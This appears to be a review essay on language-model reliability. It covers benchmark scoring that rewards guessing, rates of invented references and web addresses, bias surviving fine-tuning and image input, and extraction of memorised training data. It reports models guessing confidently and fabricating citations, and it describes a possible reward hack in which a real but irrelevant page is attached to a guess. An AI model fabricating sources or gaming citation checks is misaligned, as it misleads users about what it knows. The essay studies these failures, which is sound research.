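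A review of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge, found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right can then expect a score of

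$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75 per cent threshold.) Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, mostly in specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a specialised test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often abstains would do best under a harsh penalty and one that usually guesses would do best under a mild penalty, but neither could adjust its answers to the penalty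 in use.

The arithmetic of this argument is correct, but its claim about causes is less certain because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules. Developers care about benchmark scores, but models may also guess because human raters like confident answers, or because base models already guess.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, the testing firm's benchmark of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not answer correctly:

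$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55 per cent. These rates exclude questions the models answered correctly, so they are not the share of all answers that were wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

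Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 per cent of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon, the stronger model that Google released two weeks after opening Argon to paying users, guessed on 11 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 per cent. Artificial Analysis had measured Argon at 15 per cent a month earlier. It had probably revised its tests since then, because GPT-6 Astra's score on its overall index also rose, from 53 to about 57, although the model had not changed.

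These models come from different companies and differ in far more than their post-training, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, all of them were first fitted to human-made data, and a range from 4 to 59 per cent is hard to explain by pretraining alone. Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later the rate had risen to 59 per cent. Three of the four people who proved the 2025 theorem worked at OpenAI, so the company's high rates are not due to ignorance of the problem.

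A low rate alone does not show that a model answers well. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September, 1 per cent, belonged to a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. The firm therefore also reports a combined score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a declined question. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50 per cent, although their proposal also requires telling the model the rule.

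The figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) show how much the choice of penalty matters. In September GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed on 51 per cent of the rest, so about 19 per cent of its responses were wrong. Argon answered 50 per cent correctly and guessed on 15 per cent of the rest, so 7 or 8 per cent of its responses were wrong. The table shows what each model would have scored, out of 100, under different penalties.

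| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 63 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 43 | 42 |
| 3 | 75% | about 6 | about 28 |
| 9 | 90% | about −107 | about −18 |

GPT-6 Astra scores well above Argon on an ordinary benchmark, which doesn't penalise wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, the two are nearly level, and with any harsher penalty Argon is ahead. Neither model was told of a penalty of 3 or 9, and either might have declined more questions if it had been. A user would also see a smaller gap than 51 against 15 per cent, because about 23 per cent of the answers GPT-6 Astra gave were wrong, compared with 13 per cent of Argon's.

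Some of the changes Kalai and colleagues asked for have begun. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index, which developers cite when they release a model. The firm also runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets the model decline to answer.

### References from memory

Made-up references are a convenient test of whether search helps, because software can check whether a cited work exists. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55 per cent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten later models without search and found fabrication rates from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had a rate of 48.8 per cent. When Naser gave the models the same topics but didn't ask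 for references, none of them produced any.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted the reference as invalid if it found no close match. The share of invalid references ranged from 14 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. It also rose with the claimed publication date, from 28 per cent for works dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025. Naser likewise found that every model invented more references when asked for recent works than for classics.

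This fits the rule about rare facts. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, but a new one appears in few, or was published after the training text ends. The invented references also resemble guesses, like the three birthdays: when Xu and colleagues repeated a request, the models often gave the same real papers, but the invented ones mostly changed. Naser suggests using repetition as a filter. References that at least three models had produced independently were real 95.6 per cent of the time.

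Some invented references end up in published papers. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security and found at least one invalid reference in 1.07 per cent of them. The share was 1.61 per cent in 2025, up from an average of 0.89 per cent over the previous five years. People made up or garbled references before chatbots existed, so only the increase is likely to be due to AI.

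### References with search

Xu and colleagues also ran their test with online search, which had no consistent effect on the share of invalid references. The average was 52.7 per cent without search and 54.8 per cent with it. GPT-5's share rose from 43 to 59 per cent, while that of Baidu's ERNIE fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

The researchers conclude that invented references reflect a basic limit of the models' knowledge, but their experiment is a poor test of search. The setting that turned on search also turned on step-by-step reasoning, so the two effects can't be separated. The researchers also used the models through another company's service, and they note that its settings may not give access to each developer's full search system. In nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. Looking up papers would probably have changed the rate more, so those models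 may have searched very little or not used the results.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the companies' own search products. They collected ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English and tried to open every web address cited. If an address didn't work, they checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for a copy showing that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated.

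| System | Apparently never existed | Existed once, now dead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 8.7% | 0.0% |
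| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 3 and 13 per cent of the cited addresses had apparently never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page it never copied would count as invented.

A search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few of these dead pages. Four of the OpenAI models cited no dead pages, and every broken address they gave was apparently invented. Rao and colleagues, who could not inspect the systems, take this as a sign that these models were writing addresses from memory. A search tool does not protect against invented addresses unless the model copies its references from the results.

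Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search many times and combine what they find into a long report. Of the web addresses they cited, 10.7 per cent had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight other systems. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, which cited 113 per question, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5 per cent, had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems.

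The closest to a matched comparison is between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate of invented web addresses was 4.8 per cent with ordinary search and 13.3 per cent in the deep research agent. This suggests that the way a company builds the system around a model can make invented addresses much more common. Rao and colleagues suspect that Google's agent blended the patterns of addresses it had retrieved into new ones, and that OpenAI's may have been restricted to pages it had visited, but only the companies could confirm this. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

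The figures of 3 to 13 per cent are far below the 14 to 95 per cent that Xu and colleagues found, but this is only weak evidence that working search prevents most inventions. The two teams used different models and questions, and one checked web addresses while the other checked titles of academic papers.

### Checking the addresses

Rao and colleagues tested a way to correct the broken addresses in a better-controlled experiment. They wrote a short program that opens an address, checks the archive if the page is missing, and reports whether the address is live, dead or probably invented. Three models answered 435 questions with search and could run this program on their own references before finishing.

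| Model | Broken addresses without the checker | With the checker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6-fold |

The questions and the models stayed the same, so the checker very probably caused the improvement. The percentages cover only addresses the program could confirm as broken. Between 10 and 20 per cent of addresses gave no clear result, usually because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. Including them would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead addresses. The improvement would still be large for GPT-5.1 but smaller for Claude.

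A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less. It ran the checker but kept proposing the same rejected addresses, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5 per cent of the addresses still did not work.

Asking a model whether a reference is valid is no substitute for checking it with a program. Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 100 references, half of them valid, with search and reasoning switched on. On average, the models were right 38 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only ERNIE scored above half, reaching 56 per cent by labelling 94 of the 100 references invalid.

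### A real page may not support the claim

A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim it is cited for. In a 2023 audit cited by Rao and colleagues, Nelson Liu's team studied search engines that write their own answers and found that the linked pages fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark for deep research agents, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

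Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is harder than checking whether the link works, because someone has to read the page and judge what it says. If a developer rewarded a model only for citing live pages, the model could earn the reward by attaching a real but irrelevant page to a guess. Readers would then find the error harder to spot than if the link were broken.

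## Does bias survive fine-tuning and image input?

Search can give a model a fact it lacks, but it doesn't change the associations in the model's weights. The critics of 2021 argued that these associations include the social prejudices of web text, and Bommasani and colleagues predicted that every model adapted from a biased base would inherit these prejudices. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this prediction the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it by changing the base model and checking whether the fine-tuned model changed too.

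### Classifiers learn bias from their examples

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for two tasks. In the first, the model read an online biography and picked the person's occupation from a list of 28. In the second, it labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. The biographies came from a dataset of more than 400,000, with the pronouns taken out. The researchers still knew which pronouns each biography had originally used, so for every occupation $y$ they could calculate

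$$\text{ratio}_y=\frac{P(\text{model picks }y\mid\text{"she" biography of a }y)}{P(\text{model picks }y\mid\text{"he" biography of a }y)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model recognises both groups equally often. It recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he".

The researchers applied a standard method for removing bias from the base model's word vectors, added random noise to those vectors, or skipped pretraining and began fine-tuning from random weights. None of these changes made much difference to the biography classifier. The gap for surgeons stayed about the same however strongly they debiased the base model. Fine-tuning on the biographies alone was enough to produce the bias, since the network without pretraining had nearly the same pattern across occupations as the ordinary version (a correlation of 0.93).

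A regression analysis supported the same conclusion. A 10 per cent higher share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent higher ratio. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the debiasing method did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in the ratio.

The toxicity classifier shows that pretraining can still matter when the fine-tuning data do not supply the bias. Steed and colleagues deleted the comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the rest, still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people on the web often use it as an insult. Across all the terms, its biases correlated at 0.93 with those of the classifier trained on every comment. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. But even when trained on all the comments, the network without pretraining was right only 67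 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the pretrained one.

Pretraining data and fine-tuning data could therefore each produce bias on their own, which explains why cleaning up only one of them often achieved little.

Steed and colleagues found that evening out the number of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data also did little to reduce the bias. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got the same result with BERT. They then used BERT's word vectors to find the 75 words closest to "he" and "she". Deleting those words from the biographies reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation. A classifier can apparently learn bias from words that suggest gender, such as "mother", even if the numbers of men and women are equal.

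### Chatbots keep much of the base model's pattern

Instruction tuning seems to leave more of the original bias in place. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which of the two people the pronoun refers to. In half the sentences the grammar allows either answer, and in the other half only one answer makes sense. The bias for an occupation $o$ is

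$$b(o)=P(\text{model picks }o\mid\text{male pronoun})-P(\text{model picks }o\mid\text{female pronoun})$$

Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the gender bias values of the base model and those of its instruction-tuned version was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. A positive value means that the model associates the occupation with men.

These correlations measure how similar the pattern of bias across occupations was before and after instruction tuning, not how much of the bias survived. If tuning had halved the bias in every occupation, the correlation would have been exactly 1. Tuning left the pattern almost unchanged but reduced the average size of the bias from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral, or about a sixth, and from 30.9 to 29.5 points in Falcon.

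The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they differ in several ways at once.

| | Steed and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | RoBERTa, which learned by filling in blanks | Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, which predict the next token |
| Later training | Many labelled examples of a single task | Instructions on a wide range of subjects |
| Measure of bias | One measure before fine-tuning, another after | The same measure before and after |
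| Test | Change the base model and see whether the classifier changes | Compare the pattern of bias before and after |

The different measures could explain part of the disagreement, because two imperfect measures of the same bias will correlate less well than one measure taken twice. The later training probably matters more, because every biography in the first study gave the model an example of what kind of person does which job, while a general set of instructions contains little information about which pronouns go with which occupations.

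Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show why this should matter. In a simple linear classifier, each training example $x$ with label $y$ changes the weights $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$-\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\big)\,x$$

where $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label 1. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. The classifier keeps whatever it learned about that feature in pretraining.

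The researchers tested the idea on image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the network on other photographs without squares. Adding a square to a test picture still changed the new classifier's answers, though less so if fine-tuning had adjusted the whole network rather than just its last layer. When the researchers scattered squares evenly across the new training pictures, fine-tuning removed the bias only if it adjusted the whole network. Both language studies fit the same principle, that later training overwrites a bias most reliably when its data deal with the same subject and it can change enough of the network. However, a large language model is much more complicated than a linear classifier, and its features overlap.

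Sivakumar and colleagues mostly tested prompts, which don't change a model's weights. Instructions to avoid stereotypes made little difference. Beginning the prompt with reversed stereotypes worked better on Llama 3 8B. The average bias was about 29 points when the prompt began with a neutral sentence such as "all people are alive", but 9 when it began by saying that most flautists are men and most drummers are women. Saying "all" instead of "most" lowered the bias only to 18, because the model overcorrected and did better on sentences that went against the stereotype (95 per cent correct) than on those that followed it (80 per cent). In Falcon, even the version with "all" left the original pattern largely intact.

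### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction datasets of two models to test how much the dataset affects cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. A correlation between a base model and its tuned version cannot show how much a different dataset would have changed these biases.

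The study used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their developers had published the training data and because the two models reacted differently to instruction tuning. They differed, for example, on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one of the tests for this bias, scored from −1 to 1, both base models were close to zero. After each model was tuned on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50.

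OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2, and fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models. A seed fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so the repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance.

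Next they measured 32 biases in each model by asking the same question with and without a misleading element. To test for anchoring, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. In the second version, they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. A model had a positive anchoring score if it gave higher answers in the second version. The test had 1,000 such cases for most biases.

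Each model then had a list of 32 scores, which one can treat as a point in a 32-dimensional space. If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, the models trained on Flan should lie close together, and so should those trained on Tulu-2. If they came mainly from the base model, the OLMo models should form one group and the T5 models another. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each point it is

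$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the points in the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups run into each other.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
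| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model therefore explained more than grouping them by instruction data, and only the grouping by base model was clearly better than chance. An algorithm that sorted the models without information about their origin also nearly separated OLMo from T5. After the instruction data was swapped, most of the models still showed belief bias in the same direction as their base model.

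However, 0.104 is a low score. Models with different bases were only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, so most of the variation had other causes, including chance. Averaged over three seeds, the scores of the researchers' own versions had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of the original tuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of the original tuned T5. In a more detailed comparison that used 6,000 scenario scores, the instruction dataset also had a statistically significant effect, about half as large as the base model's. The paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of bias holds only in comparison with these two instruction datasets.

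The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the rest of the base model. OLMo predicts the next token, while T5 learned by filling in blanks and has a different architecture. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and this might have helped the old biases survive. They partly addressed both problems by examining versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which have similar architectures, that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT. The models again grouped by base model.

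The evidence is less direct for social prejudice. Stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group were among the 32 biases, but the result covers all of them together, and most are errors such as anchoring. The models were small and open, and neither dataset was designed to reduce bias. The swap also involved only instruction tuning, so it provides little evidence about preference training, in which people can mark down a prejudiced answer.

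### Prejudice against a dialect

Preference training can remove one expression of a prejudice and leave another. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who adapted a method linguists use to study language attitudes, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English, sometimes with the same meaning, and had the models describe the person who would say each one.

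The models associated texts in African American English with more negative traits, including "dirty" and "lazy", although the prompt never mentioned race. When the researchers mentioned race, the models described African Americans comparatively favourably. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was particularly strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Neither increasing model size nor training with human feedback reduced the prejudice against the dialect.

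A likely reason is that raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but would notice prejudice against a dialect only by comparing the model's judgements of two people who said the same thing in different dialects. Preference training doesn't normally present such comparisons. Reward models may even make the prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which reward models often preferred other texts to those in African American English, and were on average 4 per cent less accurate on the African American English texts. But the comparison between GPT-4 and earlier models isn't matched, so it can't show that human feedback widened the gap.

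Newer models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-4 models. All three had received post-training meant to discourage racist text. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a paid annotator. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness, laziness and aggression.

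The African American English versions of the tweets got worse ratings, and the difference grew when the model saw both versions side by side. This matters because employers and schools might ask a model to rank applicants. The comparison may also draw attention to the dialect, because the two tweets have the same meaning and differ in little else. The pattern was less consistent in tests on other versions of Llama.

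Telling the model which dialect it was reading made the bias even stronger. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models responded favourably to open references to race, but the two tests are different. Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, and developers have good reason to cover statements about such groups in post-training, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a tweet. A model could have learned to describe African Americans favourably and still rate their dialect as unsophisticated.

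Some of the ratings are also hard to interpret. A casual tweet may really be less formal than an annotator's rewording, so a lower score for sophistication could partly reflect the annotator's style. That explanation is less convincing for ratings of laziness or stupidity.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, using the model's own rating of the standard version as the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced bias on several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time. The reduction did not reliably extend to side-by-side comparisons, even though they used the same kinds of tweets and traits. Fine-tuning against a specific bias can therefore reduce it in one rating format without reliably reducing it in a slightly different one.

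### The same questions in words and pictures

A model can also learn from an image that someone is old, poor or Black, without reading the word. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026), a set of test questions, compares words and pictures directly. It builds on BBQ, an older text benchmark in which a short story mentions two people and the question cannot be answered from the story. For example, if a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting and the model has to say who the secretary was, the right answer is "unknown".

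Rezaei and colleagues turned 12,640 of these questions into pictures, with ten pictures for each question. An image generator drew the scene and the two people separately, and software combined them. Where possible, the two people matched in age, gender and race, except for the attribute being tested. The researchers tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on both the text and picture versions. In the text version, the model read the story and chose one of the two people or "unknown". In the picture version, it saw the image and the question, and chose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown".

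The fairness score is the share of "unknown" answers. It was lower with pictures for all 23 models, by 0.291 on average.

| Model | "Unknown" answers, text | "Unknown" answers, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 23 models | 79% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96% | 54% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 92% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91% | 38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48% | 7% |

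Good behaviour in text was a poor guide to behaviour with pictures. Model size was not a reliable guide either. Larger Qwen2.5 models lost less fairness than smaller ones, but the biggest InternVL3.5 model lost the most of all. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may cope worse with pictures, because one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, lost three times as much fairness as its sister model. The InternVL3.5 results are evidence against this, since the mixture-of-experts model in that family lost much less than the 38-billion-parameter one.

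Misreading the pictures does not explain the drop. The researchers asked seven of the models which person in a picture looked, for example, wealthier or older, and the models were right 90 to 95 per cent of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B matched the best model's accuracy on this test, yet it almost never answered "unknown" to the original questions. When the researchers counted only the pictures that a model had read correctly, the fairness scores barely changed.

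The score has a serious weakness, however, because it treats every answer except "unknown" as biased. A model that picked one of the two people at random would get a fairness score of zero, even though it had no prejudice. Rezaei and colleagues therefore also checked how often the chosen person fitted the stereotype. The models picked someone more often when given pictures, but those choices fitted the stereotype 73 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in text.

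Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what changed.

| Share of all answers (approximate) | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 79% | 50% |
| Fits the stereotype | 18% | 36% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 3% | 14% |
| Stereotyped minus counter-stereotyped | 15 points | 22 points |

The calculation is approximate because it combines averages over models and because the stereotype check left out questions about wealth and most questions about race. It suggests that stereotyped answers roughly doubled, which would matter to the people affected. But the tilt towards the stereotype grew by only around 7 or 8 points, while the fairness score fell by 29 points, and much of that fall came from models guessing more often.

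The picture version also removes the story and changes the answer options from descriptions such as "the woman" to positions in the image. Adding a neutral description of the scene raised the fairness score by 0.047 on average, so the missing story accounts for some of the gap. Training may account for more of it, because questions about pictures usually have an answer in the picture, and a model trained on them has had little training in answering "unknown". Training the same model with and without unanswerable questions about pictures could test this.

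The pictures are synthetic, and the image generator is itself biased. It may have given one group friendlier faces or brighter clothes, and the model could be responding to those differences instead of the attribute under test. The models could identify religion 85 per cent of the time, so the generator must have drawn visible signs of it, such as headwear.

### Commercial models and photographs of users

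The models in *Melange* were all open. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using synthetic portraits and written descriptions of the same students. In one test, the model chose between two equally qualified students, for example for a recommendation. The researchers measured how far its choices departed from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For race, the departure was 0.009 with descriptions and 0.187 with portraits, equivalent to choosing one group about 51 and 69 per cent of the time. Bias related to health and social class also rose with portraits, but the increase for gender was small and not statistically significant.

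Li and colleagues call images a backdoor around safety training that works on text. Their results are consistent with this, but they counted refusals as neutral choices, so some of the increase in measured bias could come from GPT-4o refusing less often when it saw a portrait. Most of the ten models in the wider study favoured students from poorer backgrounds, which is not the familiar direction of bias.

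Refusals are a general obstacle to measuring bias in commercial models. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four existing image benchmarks, and the models refused to answer between 49 and 100 per cent of the questions. A benchmark that counts refusals as fair would give such a model a high score without measuring bias in the answers it does give.

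The researchers solved this by asking for something unrelated to the person in the picture. The user attaches a photograph, says it shows them, and asks for a story about an imaginary character, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. None of the models they checked refused. The researchers then compared the results for real photographs of men and women and of people from seven racial groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference).

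All 20 models tested gave different stories to different users. Characters were more often mechanics when the user was a man and nurses when the user was a woman. Averaged over gender and race, the score for stories was 29 for the 16 open models and 19 for the four commercial ones. GPT-5 scored 15 for gender and 17 for race. Some of the difference is chance, because rare occupations will never divide evenly between groups, but chance does not explain why the differences followed stereotypes. On exam questions, GPT-5's accuracy hardly depended on the photograph, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4.

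The stories may not reflect prejudice that the model learned from images. If a model is given a photograph of a female user, makes the main character resemble her, and picks a job typical for a woman, the photograph supplies only the gender, and the stereotype could come from text. Hirota and colleagues suggest that commercial models do better because their developers keep monitoring and correcting them. They did not test this, and Gemma 3, an open model family whose developer reports safety training, often scored worse than models without such training.

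### Decisions by agents

These experiments measured single answers, not the work of agents that search, use tools and act over many steps. Hirota and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li, Shirado and Das whose title states that agents' decisions reveal implicit biases in language models. The tests of choices and rankings suggest where such biases could enter. An agent that screens job applications has to compare candidates, and Kondapally and colleagues found more prejudice against a dialect in side-by-side comparisons. If the agent also opens applicants' photographs, it receives the kind of information that made GPT-4o's choices less even.

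Neutral answers to questions about a group are also weak evidence about such decisions. In Li and colleagues' study, some models that showed little bias when matching students with words still favoured certain groups when choosing between candidates. However, biased associations were correlated with biased choices across models and attributes, at about 0.73 on average. How warmly a model responded after seeing a student's portrait was unrelated to its choices, so an employer could not judge an agent's fairness by how kindly it writes about applicants.

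## Do later systems still leak private and copyrighted data?

An AI hiring agent can reveal an applicant's phone number because the number was in the model's training text, or because the agent has just read it in an email. The early critics wrote mainly about leaks from training text, since few language models could read email then. Many agents now can, and a fix for one kind of leak may not prevent the other.

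### What counts as memorised

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model had memorised passages from its training text. They gave the model the words that came before a passage and had it continue with the most probable token at every step. If it completed the passage exactly, they called the passage extractable. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the same digits, the number is extractable. To exclude lucky guesses, they required 50 correct tokens in a row, or about 25 words.

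Chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so they may recite a passage only some of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the chance $p$ that a model would recite a 50-token passage exactly, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, $p$ would be only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1 per cent. Text the model has never seen scores far below this threshold. In a novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even a trillionth of it.

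A successful extraction shows that the weights hold the passage in some form, because the prompt did not contain it. Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the weights don't hold it, since a different prompt might have worked.

### What makes a model memorise more

The best-known early demonstration of such leaks was on GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) picked out 1,800 samples of its output that they suspected were copied from its training text. OpenAI checked them and found that 604 were copies. Most were harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 16 contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

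Large models can recite passages from their training text without overfitting, which means predicting training text much better than new text. Many researchers had expected large models not to do this, because they thought memorisation came with overfitting. GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10 per cent lower than on other text, but this is an average, and a model can recite a few hundred passages without noticeably changing the average.

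The 2022 study turned this into a rule. Carlini and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their known training data. The share of passages completed exactly, $M$, rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$M(N)\approx M(N_0)+19\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40 per cent of the passages, so the formula gives about 53 per cent for the 6-billion-parameter model. A GPT-2 model of similar size to the smaller one, trained on different web pages, completed only 6 per cent, and most of those were predictable text such as number sequences. This suggests that larger models don't complete more passages simply because they are better at guessing.

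Memorisation also increased with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data and of the prompt's length. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450. These percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages that occur often in the training data. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, which is about 8 gigabytes of text.

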